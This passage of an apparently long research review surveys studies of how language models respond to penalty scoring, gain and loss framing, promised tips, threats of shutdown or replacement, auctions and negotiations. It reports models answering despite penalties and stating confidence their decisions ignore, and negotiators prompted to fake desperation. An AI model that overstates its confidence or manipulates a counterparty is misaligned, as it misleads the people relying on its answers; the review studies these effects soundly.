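| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule improved every model's score at a penalty of 1, so these models made some use of it. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have done better by never answering. Even the best-scoring model at a penalty of 9, with a score of −1.01, must have answered at least 11% of the questions incorrectly.

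Kalai and colleagues chose the reward wording because it is simpler, and say that a small check with error penalties "suggested similar performance". This is the only direct evidence on the two wordings from models of this strength, and it points to a small effect. But it is weak evidence that the frame made no difference, because a model can score similarly while abstaining at a different rate. When a model is about as sure as the threshold requires, answering and abstaining score the same on average.

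### Ignoring the penalty or misjudging confidence

A model that answers too often may be ignoring the penalty, or it may account for the penalty but overestimate its chance of being right. It may also be reacting to the frame, answering more under one wording of the rule than another. The scores in the table can't distinguish these failures. Kalai and colleagues call the negative scores strong overconfidence, but a model that knew it had only a 60% chance of being right and ignored the penalty would also score below zero.

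Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, came closer to separating the first two failures by also asking models how confident they were. They tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 points. At the highest penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty rose.

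The researchers then replaced each model's decisions with the best ones given its stated confidence. If a model said it was 80% sure and the threshold was 91%, they counted the question as unanswered. The table shows the effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that never answers scores 0.

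| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The improvement from one score to the other is what a model lost by not acting on its stated confidence. If the improved score is still below zero, the shortfall must come from overconfidence, because accurate confidence and the right threshold would give an average of at least zero. GPT-5-nano lost points almost entirely because it answered even when its stated confidence was low. Qwen3-Next also failed to act on its stated confidence, and it was overconfident, since it usually stated very high confidence and was often wrong.

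Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever drives its decisions. If so, this mismatch could explain some of the apparent disregard for the penalty.

The near-total lack of response seems to conflict with the finding that four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The two experiments used different models, questions and rules, so wording is only one possible reason for the apparent discrepancy.

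### Giving the model the odds

Another way to separate the failures is to remove the need to judge confidence. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of its scoring rules gave 0 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for refusing, so answering could never score higher than refusing. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble among four options, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

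The models could therefore work out that refusing was best, but often failed to do so when they were also given a question. Misjudged confidence can't explain this failure, because under this rule even an answer the model is sure of scores no more than a refusal. The models may have treated the question as something to answer and given the rule little attention.

Splitting the task into three separate prompts improved scores when wrong answers were heavily penalised. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. On the science questions, with 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score rose from −3.47 to −1.31, and GPT-4o's rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt brought no consistent improvement. When guessing was worthwhile, the separate prompts lowered scores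 slightly. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average fell from 0.40 to 0.36 on a scale where answering everything correctly scores 1.

One sample of a model's reasoning in this study looks like loss aversion. The model was 95% confident under a rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, so answering was worth 0.55 points on average, but it concluded that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. A person who otherwise weighed the outcomes in proportion to their points would need a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) above about 2.4 to agree. The sample shows that a model can also overreact to a penalty, but not how common this is.

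Moon's prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to submit it. At a stated chance of 70%, for example, the model should submit the answer if the threshold for submitting is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%.

Moon measured how much the probability of submitting fell between those thresholds when the correct decision changed, and subtracted any fall when the correct decision stayed the same. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 small versions averaged 0.04. Without a question in the prompt, they averaged 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. Wu and colleagues similarly found better behaviour in a pure gamble.

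The result is most convincing for OLMo 3, which relied mainly on the stated chance. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about equally on the stated chance and their own estimate of whether the answer was right, so misjudged confidence could still have caused some of their errors.

A model that follows the rule when given the odds also may not follow it in other settings. Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, scored 0.46 with its own answers and stated probabilities. But when it had to judge its own chances under the "I abstain" line, its abstention rose by only 3.4 points as the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

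The small models did have some usable information about their accuracy. Moon asked each one whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. With this method, the models answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% to 9% at every threshold. At 50%, the outside threshold also scored better for all 12 versions.

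The adjustment didn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and used it on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the model answered too often. At a 75% threshold, it scored lower than it would have by never answering. A correct decision rule can therefore lose points when the confidence estimates are wrong.

### When every option is wrong

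Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and allowed the model to abstain. A right answer would have scored 4. For each model, they looked only at questions it had consistently answered correctly in their original form, so a wrong choice couldn't be explained just by the model not knowing the mathematics.

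| Model | Wrong choices, penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 1, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.2% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% |

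In the first three columns, the prompt warned that there might be no valid option and told the model to abstain in that case. Quadrupling the penalty changed the rate of wrong choices by at most 1.5 percentage points, while the warning reduced it by 8 to 30 percentage points. Stronger models also chose wrong options. With the warning and a penalty of 1, GPT-5 did so 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time.

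This experiment is a weak test of whether models ignore penalties, although its result seems to suggest that they do. With 4 points for a right answer, penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 put the confidence threshold for answering at 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that had detected that the right answer was missing should abstain under all three rules, and one with 50% confidence in a remaining option should choose it under all three. Only a model with confidence between 11% and 33% should change its decision. The wrong choices may therefore come mostly from misjudged confidence, with the models failing to detect that none of the options matched the answer they could work out.

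### Praise for caution or confidence

Prompts can offer approval instead of points as an incentive. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave mathematics problems to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, with prompts that praised either expressing doubt when uncertain or giving confident, concise answers. They ran each combination of prompt and reasoning level 24 times.

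At the medium reasoning level, the model was right 62.5% of the time whether the prompt praised caution or confidence. At the high level, it was right in 19 runs with the caution prompt and 16 with the confidence prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. It expressed doubt in three or four runs per group with the caution prompt and in one with the confidence prompt. Ahmed and colleagues counted 4 wrong answers that expressed no doubt with the caution prompt and 8 with the confidence prompt.

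These counts are small, and the two prompts aren't payoff-equivalent because they encourage different behaviour. A model that expresses more doubt when the prompt encourages doubt is following the incentive. The test suggests that wording can change how confident a model's mistakes sound, but it provides no evidence of loss aversion.

### A design that separates the failures

An experiment that combined these methods could distinguish the three failures. It would test both wordings of the rule at each of several thresholds. Half of the prompts would also state the chance that the model's answer is correct.

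| Failure | Effect of a higher threshold | Effect of supplying the chance of being right | Effect of changing the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the penalty | Little or no change in abstention | Decisions still don't follow the threshold | None |
| Misjudging confidence | More abstention, but often on the wrong questions | Decisions become correct | None |
| Reacting to the frame | More abstention | The model switches at a different chance under each wording | Different abstention rates |

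Moon's probe and Wu and colleagues' pure gamble each cover part of this design, but neither compares the two wordings with the odds stated. For a model that weighs losses twice as heavily as equal gains (λ = 2), the most informative chances to state would be between 75% and 86%, because the wording could change its decision in that range.

The prompts would have to offer abstention in the same words and give the points without naming the threshold, so that the model must use the points to decide. They should also keep the range of scores the same. In the worked example, right and wrong answers are 4 points apart in the deduction version but 1 point apart in the reward version, and a model might react to the larger numbers. Scoring 4 for a right answer, 3 for no answer and 0 for a wrong one avoids this, because these are the deduction version's scores of 1, 0 and −3 with 3 added to each.

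## Promised rewards, threatened losses and effort

A scoring rule can affect whether a model answers a question. Many prompt writers hope that promising a reward or threatening a loss will also make the model work harder on its answer. Researchers have tested imaginary tips, bonuses, fines and threats of replacement. Some of these make answers longer or make them look more thorough, but none has reliably made models more accurate.

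Most of the tests compare a reward or a threat with no incentive, so they provide little evidence about gain and loss frames. In the main exception, models usually got slightly better grades with a threatened loss than with a promised reward, but neither did better than a prompt with no incentive.

### A promised $1,000 or a threatened loss

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave 1,305 tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All five models are far behind the leading models of late 2026. The tasks ranged from writing a mystery story to counting to a billion, and some, such as physical actions, were impossible for a text model.

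Each model did every task without a prefix and with each of ten short prefixes. The reward prefix was "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward", and the loss version described money the model stood to lose. Others were threats of punishment, encouragement or statements that the task was meaningless. In separate sessions, the models rated their motivation for each task from 1 to 100.

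If failure costs $1,000 in the loss version, success is worth $1,000 more than failure in both versions, so they are payoff-equivalent.

GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including quality, completeness, creativity and effort. The performance score is the average of the seven grades.

| Model | Performance, no prefix | Reward | Loss | Effort, no prefix | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
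| GPT-4o | 5.765 | 5.484 | 5.637 | 5.825 | 5.584 | 5.829 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.648 | 5.556 | 5.633 | 5.699 | 5.622 | 5.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.284 | 5.004 | 4.656 | 5.487 | 5.195 | 4.894 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.105 | 5.010 | 5.063 | 5.276 | 5.198 | 5.288 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.462 | 5.372 | 5.351 | 5.797 | 5.890 | 5.924 |

Nahum and colleagues write that the loss raised reported motivation, effort and performance more than the reward did in every model except Llama 3.1. They compare this pattern to loss aversion. The scores mostly fit their description, although Gemini's performance was slightly lower with the loss than with the reward.

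All five models performed best with no prefix. The promised reward lowered performance by a statistically significant amount in every model. The threatened loss did so in GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini, but its effect on GPT-4o mini and Mistral was small enough to be chance. Mistral scored 0.053 points higher with the loss than with the reward only because the reward lowered its score more. Effort grades rose significantly only in Gemini, where they rose with both prefixes.

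The other prefixes did little better. The only significant improvement among the 50 combinations of model and prefix came from a prefix about competition, which raised Gemini's score by 0.07.

Making the models do worse was much easier. Calling the task meaningless lowered performance in all five models and cut GPT-4o's average answer from 512 tokens to 305 (a token is a word or part of a word). A prefix describing the task as futile also lowered every model's performance, but it included the phrase "there is no point in trying hard", which a model could take as an instruction to do less.

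### Reported motivation

The models' ratings of their own motivation poorly predicted how the prefixes affected their performance. The loss prefix raised Llama's average rating from 68 to 96, while its performance fell by 0.63 points. A threat of punishment raised GPT-4o's rating from 82 to 96 and lowered its performance by 0.45 points.

Nahum and colleagues did find that models performed better on tasks where they reported more motivation, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. This doesn't show that motivation improved performance, because a model that reports low motivation for tasks it can't do would produce the same pattern.

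The reward didn't improve the models' work, but it had a clear effect on which task they chose. When a model had to pick one of two tasks, attaching the $1,000 to one of them raised that task's share of the choices from 50% to 81%. A threat of punishment raised it to 62%. The experiment didn't test the loss prefix.

### Length and grades as measures of effort

Effort takes a person time and energy. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so the closest equivalent to effort is the number of tokens it writes. The loss prefix made answers 17% longer in GPT-4o, 11% longer in Gemini, 7% longer in GPT-4o mini and 4% longer in Mistral, but 8% shorter in Llama. The reward lengthened only Gemini's answers. These changes in length are the study's best evidence that the two frames affect how much a model does.

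GPT-4o's answers were 17% longer with the loss prefix than with no prefix, but its effort grade hardly changed and its performance grade fell.

Padding could raise the effort grade, because the grading instructions reserve the top score for a response that is "exceptionally detailed, thorough". The grades for effort and task quality had a correlation of 0.81, which suggests that both partly reflect the grader's overall judgement of the response. None of the seven grades measures whether a response matches a known correct answer.

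A length limit may also have affected the results. Nahum and colleagues cut off answers at 1,000 tokens, and Gemini's averaged 845 with the loss prefix, so many of them probably reached the limit. An answer cut off in mid-sentence can appear to show effort but be incomplete, which might explain why Gemini's effort grade rose while its overall performance fell.

### From tipping to threats

The idea of tipping a model became popular after a social media post in late 2023 suggested that tips improve answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) tested this on 11 tasks, such as judging grammar and detecting sarcasm. GPT-3.5 was right 78.6% of the time when the prompt didn't mention a tip and between 78.1% and 78.3% of the time with tips of $1 to $1,000. When the prompt said there would be no tip, accuracy was 78.0%, the same as when the prompt ended with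 "Thank you".

Among Meta's Llama 2 models, a $10 tip raised the smallest model's accuracy from 41.8% to 52.6%, while a $1,000 tip lowered the largest model's from 65.0% to 56.9%. But phrasing the question as a command also raised the smallest model's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points, so that model may have been sensitive to wording in general.

A larger test came from the Wharton School in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, August 2025). It used 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers asked each question 25 times under each of nine prompts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, an early reasoning model.

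One prompt promised a $1,000 tip for a correct answer and another promised a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy if the answer was wrong. Comparing eight prompts with the plain question on five models gave 40 comparisons for each set of questions. Five were statistically significant for the science questions and ten for the engineering questions. Fourteen of these 15 involved the two Gemini models, and some were drops in accuracy.

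One prompt was an email saying that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Some of the drops occurred because the Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of the question.

The most notable improvement was nearly 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The prompt told the model that it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that it would receive a billion dollars for doing the job fully. Any of these details, including the hint to check its work, could have caused the improvement.

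### Large swings on single questions

Large effects on individual questions can cancel out, leaving a small average effect. Changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 36 on single science questions, and from a fall of 35 to a rise of 28 on single engineering questions. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which prompt would help with which question.

Chance probably explains many of these swings. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly whatever the prompt, two sets of 25 runs will still differ by 36 percentage points or more once or twice in every hundred comparisons. The study made almost 8,000 such comparisons on the science questions alone. When a threat seems to make a model correctly answer a question it usually gets wrong, running both prompts again would help show whether the effect is real.

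### Why a tip and a kicked puppy don't match

"I'll tip you $1,000" and "I'll kick a puppy" describe different outcomes, so they are not gain and loss framings of the same incentive. The first promises the model money for a right answer, and the second threatens to harm an animal for a wrong one. Nobody can say what size of tip would be equivalent to that harm, so the two incentives can't be made equally strong.

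The threat could also change a model's answer without any loss aversion, by making the user seem cruel or the request suspicious. To frame the same tip as a loss, researchers would tell the model that it already has $1,000 and must return it if the answer is wrong.

### Pay for correct answers

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and copying out distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts.

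| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mention of pay | 68.5% |
| No pay for performance | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| No pay, and "you are a human participant" | 68.6% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer, and "you are a human participant" | 68.6% |

Each percentage comes from 3,680 answers, so the largest difference is about 18 answers. Belotti and colleagues found no sign that opposite reactions in different models had cancelled out. For most combinations of model and task, pay changed accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and in no consistent direction.

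However, the tasks gave extra effort little chance to improve the results. The models already got at least 90% right on four of the eight tasks. On three others they got between 25% and 37% right, often because they struggled to count items in an image or copy symbols exactly. The experiment also allowed only 2,048 tokens per answer, including any reasoning, and counted longer answers as wrong. A model that responded to the bonus by working longer on a sudoku might have run out of tokens.

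The result is better read as showing that a small promised bonus doesn't improve accuracy on short, well-defined tasks. Belotti and colleagues suggest that models are always trying their hardest, because the amount of computation is fixed and leaves them no effort to adjust. This is too strong, because computation is roughly fixed only for each token, and Nahum and colleagues showed in their experiment that a prefix can change the number of tokens.

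### How a debugging agent searches

An agent has more ways to vary its effort, because it decides how many files to open and when to stop looking. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on nine debugging and code review tasks from a program of about 3,000 lines.

The agent worked with no added prompt, a prompt that expressed trust in it, or one that told it to "deliver excellence or be replaced". WUJI ran all nine tasks five times under each condition. The table shows the average totals per run. The task description mentioned the surface issues but not the hidden ones.

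| Measure | No added prompt | Trust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation steps | 27.6 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Surface issues | 30.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| Hidden issues | 38.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

With the trust prompt, the agent took 74% more steps and reported 25% more hidden issues than with no added prompt. With the fear prompt, the increases were 12% and 10%, which could be due to chance. WUJI concludes that fear doesn't motivate agents, but five runs per condition are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The difference in hidden issues between the trust and fear prompts wasn't statistically significant either.

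The trust prompt also included a five-step debugging method and a framework for moving from the immediate task to patterns in the wider system. An agent following such a method will naturally take more steps. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter would have to put the same method in both the trust prompt and the fear prompt.

In an earlier experiment with one run per condition, WUJI also wrote the trust prompt, chose the bugs and decided which issues counted as hidden. WUJI reports a total of 33 issues for the trust prompt in that experiment but 51 hidden issues, although the total is supposed to include the hidden ones. The later experiment's totals add up, so it is the better evidence. But WUJI leaves an independent check of the issues' quality and severity to future work, so a longer list of issues may not mean more real bugs.

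### Asking for better work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) compared incentives with a direct request for effort. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese.

The researchers had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and ranked the outcomes by its choices. They told the model that its text was entered in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. A panel of three models compared texts written for a high-ranked outcome with texts written for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which. Texts written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

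A direct appeal worked much better. When the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and the need to do well, the text beat one written without the appeal 76.8% of the time. The improvement was statistically significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models could therefore write texts that the panel preferred, but offering them an outcome they favoured didn't lead them to do so.

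Length probably explains part of the appeal's success. The appeal added an average of 17 words to essays, 14 to grant abstracts and 66 to incident reports, and the panel tended to prefer longer texts. But it also won 62% of the time in translation, where the original largely determines the length, and a separate model rated its translations more fluent. So some of the improvement was in style rather than length.

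The main comparison offered only gains, so the experiment doesn't test a loss frame. It also tests only incentives stated in the prompt. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found that a penalty built into a game's payoffs strongly affected models' behaviour, while stated incentives had much less effect.

### Effort, style and correctness

The evidence for an effect is strongest for the outcomes least related to correctness. A loss prefix made most of the models tested by Nahum and colleagues write more, and a direct appeal produced texts that other models preferred. Tips, threats and bonuses had no reliable average effect in the studies by Meincke and colleagues and by Belotti and colleagues, which compared answers with known solutions.

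These findings are compatible because more text doesn't help a model that lacks a fact or misreads an image, and a more fluent translation can still contain the same mistake. Extra work should matter more on tasks where a model can find and fix its own errors, such as writing a program. WUJI's agent could do this, but the experiment counted reported issues instead of checking whether the program worked.

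None of these studies compares a reward with a matching loss on long tasks that have checkable results. Loss-framed pay has close to zero effect on people in real workplaces, on average, so there is no strong reason to expect a large effect in models. A developer can test whether deducting points improves a model's code by comparing the number of tests passed under a gain frame, under a loss frame and with no mention of points. Recording the length of each attempt would also show whether the model worked longer without passing more tests.

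## Auctions, bargaining and group decisions

The result of an auction, negotiation or vote depends on other parties as well as the model, so a frame can change both how the model values the outcome and how it expects others to behave. In the most direct comparison of gain and loss frames in such a setting, which used auctions, models bid slightly less under the loss frame, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody appears to have run a matching comparison for negotiation.

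### An auction with a correct answer

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (September 2026) had models bid in second-price auctions. Each auction had three bidders, and the prize was worth a different amount to each, drawn at random from $0 to $49. Each bidder submitted one sealed bid, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid.

The best strategy is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not the price, which is the highest rival bid. Suppose the prize is worth $30 to you. If the highest rival bid is $25, bidding $27 instead of $30 saves nothing, since either bid wins and earns you $5. If the highest rival bid is $28, a bid of $27 misses a $2 profit. If it is $33, a bid of $35 wins the prize at a $3 loss.

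This holds for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. The auction therefore has a correct answer, unlike the disease problem and most other framing tests.

The researchers chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B because they understood the task but still made mistakes. All four models were old by late 2026. When given a plain description of the rules, they bid $2.67 too little on average. The shortfall was $0.49 for Claude, $1.63 for Gemini, $3.28 for GPT-4o and $5.27 for Gemma. People tend to bid too much in laboratory auctions of this kind.

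The models also wrote a short plan before each bid, most commonly to bid just below the prize's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but GPT-4o planned to bid below value about as often when winners paid the second-highest bid (68% of plans) as when they paid their own (66%). The underbidding therefore looks more like a strategy for one type of auction being misapplied to the other than like loss aversion.

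### The same auction as gains or losses

Zhu and colleagues then added different descriptions of the payoffs. The gain frame counted up from zero, and the loss frame counted down from the most the model could win. An endowment prompt gave the model some money and described any payment as a deduction from it. Another prompt asked the model to compare the prices at which it would sell and buy the prize.

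| Prompt | Average bid minus value | Average distance from value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rules | −$2.67 | $3.13 |
| Gain frame | −$2.51 | $3.06 |
| Loss frame | −$3.44 | $3.73 |
| Endowment | −$3.40 | $4.00 |
| Selling and buying prices | −$2.17 | $2.46 |

In the last column, a bid $3 too high and a bid $3 too low count as equally wrong. That column's figure for the plain rules comes from a slightly different set of runs.

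Bids were 93 cents lower under the loss frame than under the gain frame. But after a correction for the 20 prompts tested, the gain, loss and endowment prompts had no statistically significant effect on how far bids were from value. The endowment prompt came closest to significance (adjusted p = 0.10, against 0.93 for each of the other two). These tests compare each prompt with the plain rules, so they don't directly test the 93-cent difference. The loss frame moved Claude's bids closer to the correct answer and the other three models' bids further away.

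Even if the difference is real, it would cost a bidder little. A bidder with a $30 prize and two rivals who bid correctly earns about $3.75 per auction on average by bidding $30. Bidding $3.44 too low reduces that by about 14 cents, and bidding $2.51 too low by about 7 cents.

The gain frame also mistakenly included the statement "you cannot lose money", which is true only if the model never bids above the prize's value. A model that relied on this statement would have less reason to avoid high bids, so the frames differed in more than how they described the same payoffs.

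### What loss aversion predicts

Zhu and colleagues write that the lower bids under the loss and endowment prompts are the opposite of what a naive application of loss aversion would predict. They don't explain the prediction, but for the loss frame the reasoning is probably that a bidder who starts with $30 loses all of it by failing to win the prize, but only $20 by winning at a price of $20. If losses count double, avoiding the extra $10 loss feels worth $20, so the bidder should bid more.

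A more careful application predicts no change. When both losses count double, winning is still better than losing at any price below $30, so $30 remains the best bid.

Loss aversion could predict lower bids under the endowment prompt. If λ is 2, a bidder who counts the payment as a loss and the prize as a separate gain would bid at most $15 for a $30 prize, because paying $15 would feel like losing $30. Bids did fall, but by far less. With an average prize worth about $24.50, the average bid fell from roughly $21.83 to $21.10, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.03. This is close to the estimates for recent models in lotteries.

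The loss frame's instruction to think carefully about losses could also have lowered bids by itself, because models in this experiment responded strongly to instructions to be cautious. Their average shortfall grew to $4.71 when the prompt told them to be risk-averse. A fairer comparison would add an equally strong instruction to the gain frame, such as "think carefully about what you might gain".

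### Matching students to schools

The researchers tried the same kinds of frames on a task without prices, in which four students each rank four schools. Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, and this repeats until everyone has a place. A rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances elsewhere, so the best strategy is to rank the schools honestly.

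With the plain rules, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order, or about one pair in every four rankings. Zhu and colleagues describe every frame as harmful and Claude as especially sensitive, though the results for the frames were noisy. The prompt about selling and buying prices produced the most errors, about 12.6%, perhaps because such prices mean little in a task where nobody pays. If gain and loss wording both made the rankings worse, the most likely cause is that the extra text distracted the models.

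Explaining the rules worked much better. A prompt explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what they pay, reduced the average shortfall in the auction from $2.67 to $1.53. In the school task, errors fell from 4.2% to 0.2% when the prompt included a statement that rejections only redirect an application.

Even without such help, the newer models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within 3 cents of the correct answer on average. The study reports no results for these models under gain or loss frames. But a different rewording, which called the highest rival bid the "price to win", put Claude Sonnet 5's bids $8.70 away from the correct answer on average. It did not affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 had carefully worked out the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bid, so wording can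 mislead even a model that calculates well.

### Negotiating over gains or losses

Framing affects how people negotiate. Neale and Bazerman found in 1985 that negotiators who saw their outcomes as gains conceded more and settled more often than those who saw them as losses.

Prospect theory can explain this by treating a settlement as the sure option and holding out as the gamble. Suppose a seller asks $240,000 for a house but would accept as little as $225,000. A buyer offers $230,000. If the seller refuses, they are equally likely to end up with $235,000 or $225,000.

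A seller who measures an offer from their minimum price faces a choice between a sure gain of $5,000 and an even chance of gaining $10,000 or nothing, and the value function favours accepting. If the seller measures from the asking price instead, the same choice is between a sure loss of $10,000 and an even chance of losing $5,000 or $15,000, and the value function slightly favours holding out.

An equivalent test on models would give two groups of negotiators the same limits and offers, but describe the results to one group as gains and to the other as losses. Without such a test, the available evidence comes from experiments on opening prices, emotions and pleading.

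### Opening prices

The experiments on opening prices reveal a problem for any framing test. In the house example, the loss frame draws attention to $240,000 and the gain frame to $225,000. The seller might hold out for more in the loss frame only because it has a higher number in mind, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) raised the opening price of a camera from $520 to $550. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro then paid $445 instead of $432, Gemini 1.0 Pro paid $470 instead of $455, and Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $481 instead of $476. These average prices rose by between about a fifth and a half of the $30 increase.

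In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.72 between the seller's first offer and the final price. This is weaker evidence of anchoring because the sellers' costs also varied, and a seller with higher costs has good reason to both open and settle higher. The buyers and sellers also tended to propose the midpoint between the last two offers, which would carry part of a high opening price into the final price.

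But a prominent number doesn't always pull the price towards it. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the source of the figures in the house example, compared four small OpenAI models with people. Everyone saw the $240,000 asking price. Privately, buyers could pay up to $235,000 and sellers could accept no less than $225,000. People typically settled halfway between those limits, at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at the seller's minimum, which they often revealed early when playing the seller.

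Models like these would be poor subjects for a framing test, because a gain frame can't make the seller concede any more if the price is already at the seller's minimum. An experimenter would need models whose deals vary, and would have to mention $225,000 and $240,000 in both prompts.

### Emotions and pleading

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, assigned emotions to buyers and sellers who negotiated the sale of 350 consumer products. The five models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Happy buyers reached a deal 28.9% of the time, buyers with no assigned emotion 15.3%, fearful buyers 3.5% and angry buyers 0.4%. The rates are low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's costs, so no acceptable deal was possible.

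Happy buyers got an average discount of 10.1% and fearful buyers 17.4%. This looks like the human pattern, in which gain-framed negotiators settle more often but concede more. But the averages cover only completed deals, and fearful buyers completed so few that their average may reflect which negotiations succeeded. Assigning an emotion also differs from describing payoffs as gains or losses. The main prompts included instructions on how to behave, such as responding firmly when angry, although prompts that only named the emotion gave similar results.

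A negotiator's language can also influence the other side. Bianchi and colleagues told one GPT-4 negotiator to fake desperation and beg, which raised its payoff by about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. In a game about splitting $100, a negotiator told to be cunning and insulting got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about the same as without the instruction, because more negotiations ended without a deal.

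The desperate negotiator appealed to sympathy, so its success doesn't show that the other model was loss-averse. A counterparty that repeatedly frames its requests in terms of losses over a long task might have a similar influence.

### A vote on who survives

Framing had a much larger effect in a voting problem. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) asked 82 models to imagine that every living person must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives. Anyone who chooses B dies if most people choose A, but survives if most people choose B.

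According to one prompt, choosing A guarantees your survival and choosing B could kill you. According to the other, B voters die if A wins a majority, and "everyone will survive" if B does. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. Models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt and 68.8% of answers to the second.

| Model family | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, collective wording |
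|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen | 5% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |

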